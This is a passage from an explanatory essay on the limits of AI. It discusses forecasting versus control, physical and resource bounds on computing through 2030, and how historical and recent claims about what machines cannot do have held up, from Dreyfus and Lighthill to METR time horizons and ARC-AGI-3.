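Limits on prediction may also matter less than they seem, because an agent can sometimes control a system that it can't predict. Someone balancing a broom on one hand can't predict where it would be leaning ten seconds later if left alone, but they can keep it upright by watching it and correcting each small tilt before it grows.

The same method works on the doubling rule. Suppose an agent wants to keep the sequence repeating 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and can measure each number to within 0.001. If it can only watch, its forecast is useless after about eight steps. If it can also nudge the number towards the target at every step, the error doubles to at most 0.002 before each nudge brings it back to at most 0.001, as long as the agent keeps nudging. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how to use small nudges like these to hold chaotic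 systems on a repeating path.

Chaos helps with steering, since small nudges can have large effects. Vonich and Hakim's adjustments changed GraphCast's simulated weather for weeks, though they were no larger than ordinary errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere. But Vonich and Hakim knew the outcome they wanted and could try as often as they liked. Someone trying to steer the real atmosphere with a single nudge would have to predict the nudge's effects, and the forecast-range formula would limit how far ahead they could do so.

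In their argument, Narayanan and Kapoor define power as "the ability to modify one's environment". An AI system that forecast elections no better than people do could still gain that kind of power by reacting faster to events or preparing for several outcomes. The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments didn't have to predict a whole conversation, because it could read each reply before writing the next message.

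Control of this kind requires frequent information and repeated chances to act, but many decisions offer only one chance. For those, an agent must predict what its action would change. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that AI systems haven't yet been shown to make such predictions well. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" than on ordinary ones. In autumn 2026, experts at the institute thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters on these questions, and they were preparing a new test.

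## Physical bounds, and shortages of power, chips and data

Physics limits how much computing a given amount of energy, matter or time can provide. But today's machines are so far from most of those limits that AI developers are likely to run short of electricity, chips or training text first.

### What physics allows

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat whenever it erases a bit of information, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. Cooling the computer lowers this minimum but doesn't reduce total energy use, because even a perfect refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the cooling saved.

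Landauer's bound applies only to steps that lose information. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Three different pairs of inputs give 0, so nobody can work back from a 0 to the inputs. A reversible computer would keep enough information to run every step backwards, so the bound sets no minimum on its energy use. The bound therefore depends on how a computer is designed, but it covers every AI chip in ordinary commercial use.

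A machine's energy also limits its speed. In 1998 Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy *E* above its lowest possible energy takes at least *h*/4*E* seconds to reach a state fully distinguishable from its current one, where *h* is Planck's constant. The machine must contain this energy but doesn't have to use it up.

Seth Lloyd applied this theorem to a one-kilogram computer in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), assuming all its mass was available as energy (*E* = *mc*²). His "ultimate laptop" would run at hundreds of millions of degrees. In the 1960s, Hans Bremermann had used the uncertainty principle to derive a speed limit a quarter as high as Lloyd's.

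| Bound | Formula | Value | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer | *kT* ln 2 | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit at 300 K | The computer erases information |
| Margolus–Levitin | 4*E*/*h* | 6 × 10³³ operations a second per joule | Each operation ends in a fully distinguishable state |
| Lloyd | 4*mc*²/*h* | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second per kilogram | As above, and all the mass serves as energy |
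| Bremermann | *mc*²/*h* | 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second per kilogram | All the mass serves as energy for signalling |
| Speed of light | distance/*c* | 3.3 billionths of a second per metre | No signal travels faster than light |

The limits on speed are not firmly established. In 2017 Stephen Jordan described quantum systems that could compute arbitrarily fast with a given amount of energy, and argued that a real limit also needs assumptions about how densely a machine can store information and how fast signals travel. Even if Lloyd's figure is right, exponential running times remain a barrier, since in a year his laptop could try all 2ⁿ possibilities only up to about *n* = 193.

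The speed of light, unlike the other bounds, already affects engineers. The clock in Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, ticks 1.83 billion times a second, and light travels only 16 cm in one tick. A signal therefore takes more than 1,800 ticks to cross a 300-metre data centre. Distant chips can still work on separate parts of a problem at the same time, so the delay matters only when one chip must wait for another's result.

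### How close chips are to the bounds

The H100 draws 700 watts and does about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That is 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, or about 240 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit.

This ratio exaggerates the room for improvement, because one operation involves many bits and real circuits need a safety margin. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated a more realistic ceiling for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all chips today. They counted at least 30 transistor switches for each operation on 4-bit numbers, and perhaps as many as 3,000. Each switch needs at least ten times Landauer's minimum energy to be reliable. Charging the wires between transistors takes more energy still, and the capacitance of a centimetre of wire has barely changed since 2007.

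Their central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. By the school method, a 16-bit multiplication takes about 4² = 16 times as much work as a 4-bit one. So:

- estimated ceiling = 4.7 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 16 ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule
- H100 = 10¹⁵ ÷ 700 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule
- room for improvement ≈ 207 times

Even at that ceiling, each operation would use about 1.2 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. One standard deviation in the estimate of the ceiling is a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range of about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, as Ho and colleagues report for graphics chips, chips would reach the central estimate about 21 years after the H100.

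It also excludes reversible chips, chips that compute with light, and several other alternatives. But it is optimistic about memory, because it mostly includes the short wires inside the arithmetic unit and not the long ones that carry numbers from elsewhere. A table from Hennessy in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* shows that fetching data from memory outside the chip takes over a thousand times as much energy as a 16-bit multiplication.

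Electricity is still a small part of the cost of AI computing. Ho and colleagues calculated that running a $30,000 H100 for five years would use about $3,000 of electricity. If chips became much cheaper, though, energy costs would limit how far the price of computing could fall.

### What could run short by 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated how large a training run each resource would allow by 2030. The computing used for the largest runs had been growing about fourfold a year. Training GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

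| Resource | Supply for one run by 2030 | Largest run, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts (GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US regions | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delay | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

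Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's, was likely to be feasible. It expected power to run short first, then chips.

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. Each needed about 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, a switch to 8-bit numbers to double that, and training to last three times as long. Power would then have to grow by 5,000 ÷ 24, or about 200 times, to roughly 6 gigawatts. That is little more than 1% of average US electricity production in 2023, but aluminium smelters, which are among the most power-intensive industrial sites, use only about 1 gigawatt each.

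The data estimate has such a wide range partly because, by a common rule of thumb, the computing used in training grows with the square of the data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and the most efficient model has about one parameter for every 20 tokens, so 50 times as many tokens would support a run 2,500 times larger. Epoch's upper figure also includes images, video and sound, and assumes that developers can reuse data. It doesn't count text written by AI models, which might add a lot.

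Communication delay limits training because the layers of a network run one after another, and each batch of examples has to wait for the adjustments from the previous one. Larger batches mean fewer waits, but beyond a certain size the extra examples add little to what the network learns. Another Epoch paper is less optimistic. According to the Longterm Wiki's summary, it found that runs above about 2 × 10²⁸ operations become inefficient on current hardware, because moving data takes longer than the arithmetic. Larger runs would still be possible, though wasteful, up to about 2 × 10³¹ operations.

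### The figures for 2026

Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, which lists its results up to November 2026, shows little sign of a slowdown at the largest sites. The record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year. If training runs also lengthen by 20% a year, as Epoch assumed in 2024, the largest run that one site can support grows by a factor of about 3.9 a year, which almost matches the earlier trend.

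Chip production is also growing fast. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter. The computing power of all AI chips sold has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If Broadcom's shipments grew at that rate, they would total 100 million H100-equivalents by about the middle of 2029. That was Epoch's central estimate of the number available for a single training run in 2030, though Broadcom's customers would never pool all their chips for one run.

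But 2.5 is well below 3.3, so the largest data centre is taking a growing share of the world's new computing, which can't continue indefinitely. Training also competes for computing with the use of finished models, and Epoch AI estimated in May that demand for that use was growing much faster than supply. Developers can still take a larger share for a while, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing in 2025.

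Money may be the tightest limit on the present growth rate. In April 2025 Epoch projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 GW, as reported in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* put the capacity of all US AI data centres at about 5 GW. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and this spending is growing about fourfold a year. Three more years of that growth would bring it to about $2.5 trillion a year, several times the revenue of any company today. Either spending growth slows before 2030 or AI revenue grows far beyond anything in business history.

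### Which shortages could ease, and when

The power shortage has the clearest timetable. Epoch AI estimated that a company willing to pay for new gas or solar plants could have them within three to five years, though bottlenecks in the wider electricity system might slow this down. A company that decided to build at the end of 2026 could therefore have the extra power between late 2029 and late 2031.

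There is no comparable date for chips and memory. Dylan Patel, head of the research firm SemiAnalysis, argued in a March 2026 interview that the main bottleneck was already moving from power to chip manufacturing. According to a summary of the interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026), he expects the tightest limit by 2030 to be the supply of extreme-ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns on chips and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. If he is right, the chip shortage will be getting worse just as new power plants open. He thought the supply of these machines could cap AI computing worldwide at about 200 GW a year. A 6 GW training run would need only 3% of that, so the cap would restrict the total amount of AI in use long before it ruled out one very large run.

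The supply of human-written text won't grow much over time. Epoch AI expected the indexed web, with about 500 trillion words, to grow by only half by 2030. Communication delay won't shrink on its own either, because engineers would need to redesign the connections between chips or the way networks train.

### Dettmers and Fu on the end of hardware progress

In December 2025 Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI and an expert on running models with low-precision numbers, argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that hardware progress was nearly over. AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can do. His argument starts with moving data. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but a chip also has to bring in the numbers, and the resources needed to move them rise steeply with distance. A designer could fit far more arithmetic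 units on a chip, but the memory couldn't supply data fast enough to keep them busy.

Dettmers thinks graphics chips' performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Since then, he argues, chipmakers have relied on improvements that work only once, such as faster memory and the moves to 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. He expected gains from better ways of connecting chips in racks to run out in 2026 or 2027. Steady progress in AI needs exponentially more computing, and in the past falling computing costs offset much of the expense. Without them, spending has to grow exponentially, and he expected scaling to last only one or two more years.

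Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, replied a week later. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. Leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' peak arithmetic, and running a finished model often uses less than 10%. Current models are also a poor guide to what current hardware can do, because developers trained them on older chips and very large clusters of the newest chips had yet to produce a model.

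Dettmers and Fu disagree partly about what the idle 80% means. If arithmetic units are idle because memory can't supply data fast enough, as Dettmers's argument implies, better software can recover only some of the loss. Evidence from 2026 suggests that it can recover a good deal. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* describes a case where software changes raised a chip's output 110-fold in 26 days, but the first version barely worked, so most such gains will be far smaller. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.8 came from getting more out of each unit of arithmetic, whether through software or better-balanced chips.

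But the gains Fu describes couldn't sustain the old growth rate for long. Going from 20% to 100% utilization would be a fivefold gain, equal to about 14 months of fourfold annual growth. Even the 207-fold improvement that Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu thought possible would cover less than four years. Most of the growth has to come from buying more chips, and Anthropic's spending, which was only $433 million in all of 2023, fits Dettmers's view that scaling is becoming very expensive.

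His conclusion about AGI also depends partly on his definition, which includes physical work, and on his view that the data for training robots will remain too expensive. He also believes the transformer is close to the best design physics allows, but he doesn't prove it. In a later debate, *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), the two men agreed that AI agents were already very useful, and the topics to watch included designs other than the standard transformer.

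### Why a limit on computing doesn't limit capability

Dettmers himself pointed out that two small Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, had matched the best models with modest resources. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so a model trained in 2028 could be better than one trained in 2026 even if both used the same number of operations.

To measure this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. (Anson Ho also led the work on chip efficiency.) They gave each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale, so that a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get about 50%. They then related capability *C* to the number of training operations *F*:

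*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

The number *k* measures how much capability improves with more computing, and *b* measures the quality of the methods and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δ*b*/*k*). With the central values of 0.297 for Δ*b* and 0.168 for *k*, that factor is about six.

The uncertainty is enormous because *k* is in the exponent. The researchers could estimate it only from families of models that shared one training method, and they had enough data for three, all from Meta:

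| Family used to estimate *k* | *k* | Yearly fall in computing needed | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 times | 2–10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1–10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7–50 |

Overall, the estimates range from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50. If the researchers instead track the models with the best methods at each date, whether or not those models were the most capable, the central estimate is a ninefold improvement a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

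A more useful figure for forecasters is how fast models would improve if training runs stopped growing. Ho and colleagues found that the best models had been gaining about 0.55 points of capability a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With computing held fixed, they estimate a gain of about 0.3 points a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. Halting the growth of training runs might therefore cut the pace of progress roughly in half, but the cut could be as small as a tenth or as large as four-fifths.

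Even this assumes that better methods would keep arriving at the same rate. Finding them takes experiments, which account for about a third of AI's power demand according to Epoch AI, so a shortage of computing could also slow the search. The formula also assumes that new methods help equally at every scale, which the researchers didn't have enough data to test.

Any given ability must require some minimum amount of computing, but nobody knows what that minimum is for human-level thought. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, a small fraction of what one H100 draws. Dettmers argues that the brain has reached its energy limit, because a pregnant woman couldn't get enough energy from food for herself and a baby with a larger brain. If so, the limit comes from human digestion and doesn't apply to a data centre. The brain's efficiency shows that no law of physics requires a power station's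 output for human-level intelligence, though it doesn't prove that chips can be as efficient.

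## How past claims about machine limits have fared

It is too early to judge Dettmers's forecast that hardware progress is nearly over, but many older claims about the limits of machines can now be checked against what happened. The people who made these claims rarely said whether they meant a fundamental, design or practical limit, so the first step is to work out which kind they meant.

### Dreyfus on chess and common sense

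In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) compared this and other promises with the results so far. A program by Simon and two colleagues had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960, and Dreyfus wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess".

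Dreyfus thought the trouble was "a matter of principle rather than simply of practice". A chess program that judges positions, for example, needs a definition of "danger". Whether a piece is in danger depends on which pieces defend it, who is ahead and whether a checkmate is coming, and some of those depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. Dreyfus argued that a programmer must either keep the definitions crude, so that the program plays badly, or refine them until they become circular. He thought people avoid this by making their definitions only as precise as the situation requires.

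Dreyfus thought everyday problems were even harder for machines. Someone betting on a horse usually looks at its age, jockey and past performance, but the race may depend on whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. No program can check every fact that might matter, and one that ignores some of them will sometimes miss a decisive one. Dreyfus put translation, riddles and the recognition of distorted patterns in the same group. He thought these activities required a completely different sort of machine, of which the brain was the only example.

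Dreyfus's claim covered every digital computer, and he had no proof of it. The chess part failed first. Seymour Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) describes a game Papert arranged between Dreyfus and a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. The program beat Dreyfus soundly. Dreyfus replied that he had been stating a fact about 1965, not making a prediction. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A program like Deep Blue doesn't need a perfect definition of when a piece is in danger, because it can look several moves ahead and check whether the piece gets captured.

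Papert's main objection was that Dreyfus treated the failure of one algorithm as proof that every algorithm would fail. He also complained that Dreyfus never asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better.

Translation and pattern recognition took longer. Neural networks now do both well on ordinary digital chips, but in 2007 Dreyfus still believed that he had won the argument and that AI researchers had given up. His own paper quotes Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had guessed that such tasks might need a computer whose individual components don't carry out simple, easily described functions. The units in a trained neural network fit that description, but the network is still a program. Dreyfus's argument has some force against programs whose rules people write by hand, but he was wrong to extend it to every program a digital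 computer can run.

His short-term forecasts were much better. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 2*, call them "astoundingly prescient" for 1965. He correctly expected the optimism of the time to fade, and the computer chess champion that Simon had predicted arrived thirty years late. They think he erred by pushing his predictions to extremes without allowing for new methods.

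### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

In the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council asked an outsider, the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill, for his view of AI. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), written after two months of study, he singled out one general cause of the field's disappointments, the "combinatorial explosion", which is the rapid growth in the number of possible combinations as the number of items increases. If a chess position has 30 legal moves, Papert's rough figure, there are 810,000 ways to play the next four moves and 729 million to play the next six. Lighthill wrote that in automatic theorem proving, the explosion quickly cancelled out the gains from faster computers.

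John McCarthy replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" usually means a device for reducing it. The arithmetic is right for any method that has to try every combination, as with the 2ⁿ search, but it doesn't show that a task requires such a method.

The clearest example is machine recognition of handwritten characters, which Lighthill thought appeared "completely out of reach". In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten digits on American envelopes, and in the 1990s banks began using similar networks to read cheques. These networks learned from thousands of examples instead of searching through combinations of features, so both the data and the design had changed.

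Lighthill's broader forecast was more accurate. He reported that most people who had studied the work thought it unrealistic to expect general systems that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge by the end of the twentieth century. None appeared by 2000, and he refused to speculate beyond that date. He put a date on this practical limit, which most critics did not do. British academics lost confidence in AI for almost a decade after the report.

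His opponents also made wrong predictions. McCarthy bet £250 that by 1978 chess programs would be well above the level of an experienced amateur, and he lost when the Scottish master David Levy beat that year's best program. McCarthy also thought that master-level chess would need programs that recognised patterns of play, and that better searching would not be enough. Like the critics, he had misjudged which obstacle mattered, since Deep Blue later beat Kasparov mainly by examining around 200 million positions a second.

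### The argument that errors compound

LeCun, whose network had overcome one supposed limit, later proposed another. In talks in 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he argued that models which write one token at a time are bound to go wrong in long answers. Suppose each step has a chance ε of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. The chance that an answer of *n* steps stays correct is then

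*P* = (1 − ε)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per step, 37% of 100-step answers are error-free, but only 0.004% of 1,000-step answers are. LeCun thought that fixing this would require a major redesign, so he was claiming a design limit.

The formula is correct if its assumptions hold, but even then it is less pessimistic than it looks. Half the answers are free of error at a length of about 0.69/ε, which is 69 steps at a 1% error rate and 693 steps at 0.1%. Halving the error rate doubles this length, and the formula sets no limit on how far developers can reduce the error rate.

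It also treats errors as independent, with the same risk at every step of every problem. If a model instead made no errors on half of its problems and erred on 2% of steps in the other half, the average error rate would still be 1%, but about 50% of 1,000-step answers would be free of errors instead of 0.004%.

The most important assumption is that the model can't correct its mistakes. Suppose it makes a mistake at 1% of steps, but has a 20% chance of noticing and repairing it at each later step. In the long run, the work contains an unrepaired mistake 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.20), or about 5%, of the time, so the final answer is about 95% likely to be right, however many steps it took. This calculation applies only to mistakes that the model can detect and undo, such as a faulty line of code, and not to those it can't reverse, such as sending an email.

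### How long a task AI systems can finish

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has the best-known measurements of how AI performance changes as tasks get longer. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

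The best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and was around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. METR attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. These are a lower ε and more recovery, the two changes that would defeat LeCun's argument. Developers achieved them without the redesign he thought necessary, although they changed how they trained the models and gave them tools.

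METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that METR updates, also provides evidence on whether errors at each step are independent. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually runs each task six times. If every run had a 50% chance of success, only about 3% of tasks would have the same result in all six runs. Most of the risk of failure therefore comes from which task the agent gets, rather than from a constant chance of error at each step.

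In May 2026 METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The trend up to that point doesn't seem to depend much on the choice of tasks. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and most results fell within the earlier margins of error.

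But a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI system can do any job that takes a person 16 hours. METR warns that its human times come from people new to a project, who are slower than experienced staff. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, and agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it. The figure also doesn't carry over to other kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer, often with weaker data, and found similar growth but very different horizons.

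A 50% success rate is also a low standard. If the risk of failure were constant through a task, the length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time would be 69 times shorter than its 50% horizon, so 16 hours would become 14 minutes. METR hasn't measured 99% horizons, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short, but it expects them to grow at a similar rate to 50% horizons. A weaker version of LeCun's argument still holds, which is that AI systems are less reliable on longer tasks, even though the lengths they can manage keep growing.

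### Apple's puzzles

Shortly after METR's first paper, a group at Apple reported what looked like a firmer barrier. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave language models four kinds of puzzle whose size they could adjust. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Another was a river crossing, with rules about who may be left with whom. The group compared "reasoning" models, which write a long chain of thought, with similar models that answer more directly.

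The direct models did as well as the reasoning models or better on small puzzles, and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on large ones. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models only delay the collapse and meet the same "fundamental limitations."

For the Tower of Hanoi, a collapse is what the compounding formula predicts even for a very reliable model. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Suppose a model gets only one move in a thousand wrong and never corrects itself:

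| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 0.03% |

For this imaginary model, only the length of the puzzle changes between nine disks and thirteen. But compounding errors can't explain everything Apple found. One model reliably made the 31 moves for five disks but failed a river crossing that takes only 11. The reasoning models also wrote less as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed.

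The best-known reply was *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by Alex Lawsen, who credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Its main objections are that large puzzles needed more text than the models could produce, that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that the length of a solution is a poor measure of a problem's difficulty.

The objection about unsolvable puzzles is right. With a boat for three, nobody can get six or more pairs across under the rules, yet the scoring counted these cases as failures. The objection about length of output is only partly right. At about ten tokens a move, a thirteen-disk solution takes about 80,000 tokens, more than the models' limit of 64,000. But the models were already failing at ten disks, which take only about 10,000 tokens. Lawsen also found that models could write a short program that solves the fifteen-disk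 puzzle. This avoids listing every move, but the program is a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have memorized it.

Later tests supported parts of both sides. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which removes the output limit, but the models still had trouble at around eight disks. When given only solvable river-crossing puzzles, however, the models solved some with more than 100 pairs.

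Then in November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported a perfect solution to the twenty-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. For each move, they collected several answers from fresh calls to a small language model and accepted one only when it had a clear lead over the others. Voting greatly reduces errors if separate attempts at the same step fail independently. If each attempt has a 1% error rate, a majority vote of three is wrong about 0.03% of the time and a majority vote of five about 0.001%. The chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error then rises from 0.004% to 74% with three votes per step, or 99% with five.

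Meyerson and colleagues told the model which strategy to follow, so their result is about carrying out a plan, not finding one. Still, the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi was a practical limit, because a different arrangement of the same kind of model removed it within six months.

### Six months of ARC-AGI-3

Failures can disappear just as quickly on unfamiliar problems. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize foundation, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls and the goal. People can solve all the games. When the foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

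The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. Astra scored 99.9% with this harness, and the run cost less.

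The two scores came out on the same day, so the difference between them isn't progress over time. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news stories, including its own, compared the 99.9% with an earlier model's 7.8% from the Standard harness. Memory accounts for much of the difference between harnesses. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported in July that keeping the reasoning and condensing the history tripled the score of the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so poor memory explains some of the apparent inability to learn new games.

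ARC Prize, which built the test, predicted that even when AI systems solved a game, they would need many more actions than people because they would explore less efficiently. In the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels.

ARC Prize had described the benchmark as a measure of the gap between AI and people, and that gap has largely closed on this kind of game. The foundation doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most real work lacks.

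### What has held up, and a biased sample

None of these reversals disproved a theorem. Minsky and Papert's 1969 proofs about perceptrons are still valid, and no program can decide the halting problem. When a theorem seemed to fail, someone had usually applied it to a machine or task it didn't cover.

Famous failed predictions about what machines can't do are a biased sample, so they don't show that every such claim made without a proof turns out to be wrong. People retell the story of Dreyfus losing at chess because it is funny, but they don't retell the many correct forecasts that some system would not work by the following year. Optimists have been wrong too. Dreyfus quotes a researcher who expected in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. Lighthill had letters from respected scientists who thought an all-purpose, human-scale intelligence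 was possible in the 1980s.

Claims that a machine will never do something also have a lopsided record, because one success can refute them but no number of failures can confirm them. At any date, they are either wrong or undecided. A commenter on *AI prediction case study 2* suggested splitting them into forecasts with deadlines and comparing each with the simple guess that nothing will change. Judged this way, Dreyfus was right that no program would be world chess champion by 1967 or 1977, but wrong about 1997. Another commenter argued that someone who always answers "no" only sets a baseline for other forecasters to beat, and that a single correct forecast, however well argued, doesn't prove skill.

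### Testing for a practical limit

Testing whether a failure shrinks when conditions change is a better guide to machine limits than anyone's track record. The changes that mattered in these cases were more steps (chess programs that searched further), different software or tools (the harness for ARC-AGI-3), more data (handwriting) and a new design (networks instead of hand-written rules). If any such change removes a failure, the limit wasn't fundamental. If extra training removes it without a change in design, it wasn't a design limit either.

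The combinatorial explosion Lighthill described was a practical limit for chess, but a program that examines all 30 replies at every turn needs 30 times the computing to see one move further. When each further gain of the same size takes many times more computing, the limit may hold for decades unless someone finds a different method, as happened with handwriting.

Testers should also measure the error rate per step, not only whether the whole task succeeds. In the thirteen-disk Tower of Hanoi, reducing a model's error rate from 1% per move to 0.1% raises its score only from practically zero to 0.03%. Another tenfold drop, to 0.01%, raises the score to 44%. Someone who saw only the scores would report no progress followed by a sudden breakthrough, although the error rate had fallen by the same factor both times.

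A failure that persists after every attempted change is harder to interpret. It may reflect a real limit, or researchers may not have tried the right change yet, as with the multiplication network before someone put spaces between the digits. Only a proof that covers the task can show that no change will help.

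## Why forecasters disagree about learned systems

For most of the tasks people care about, no one has proved that machines must fail, so forecasters have to judge whether a machine's failures will last. In 2026, people who accepted the same theorems gave dates for human-level AI that ranged from 2027 to never. They disagreed partly because they meant different things by "human-level". Most of the remaining disagreement comes from four views about what limits a machine, and some people hold more than one.

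### A ceiling built into the networks

Yann LeCun's argument about compounding errors is only part of his case against language models. His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, argues that an intelligent agent needs a world model, a component that predicts the results of possible actions so that the agent can compare plans before acting. He doubts that a network can learn a good enough world model by predicting the next word of a text. His alternative would learn largely from video and predict an abstract description of what comes next, ignoring details such as the movement of every leaf. He expects machines of some such design to become smarter than people, so the limit he claims applies to the design of language models rather than to machines in general.

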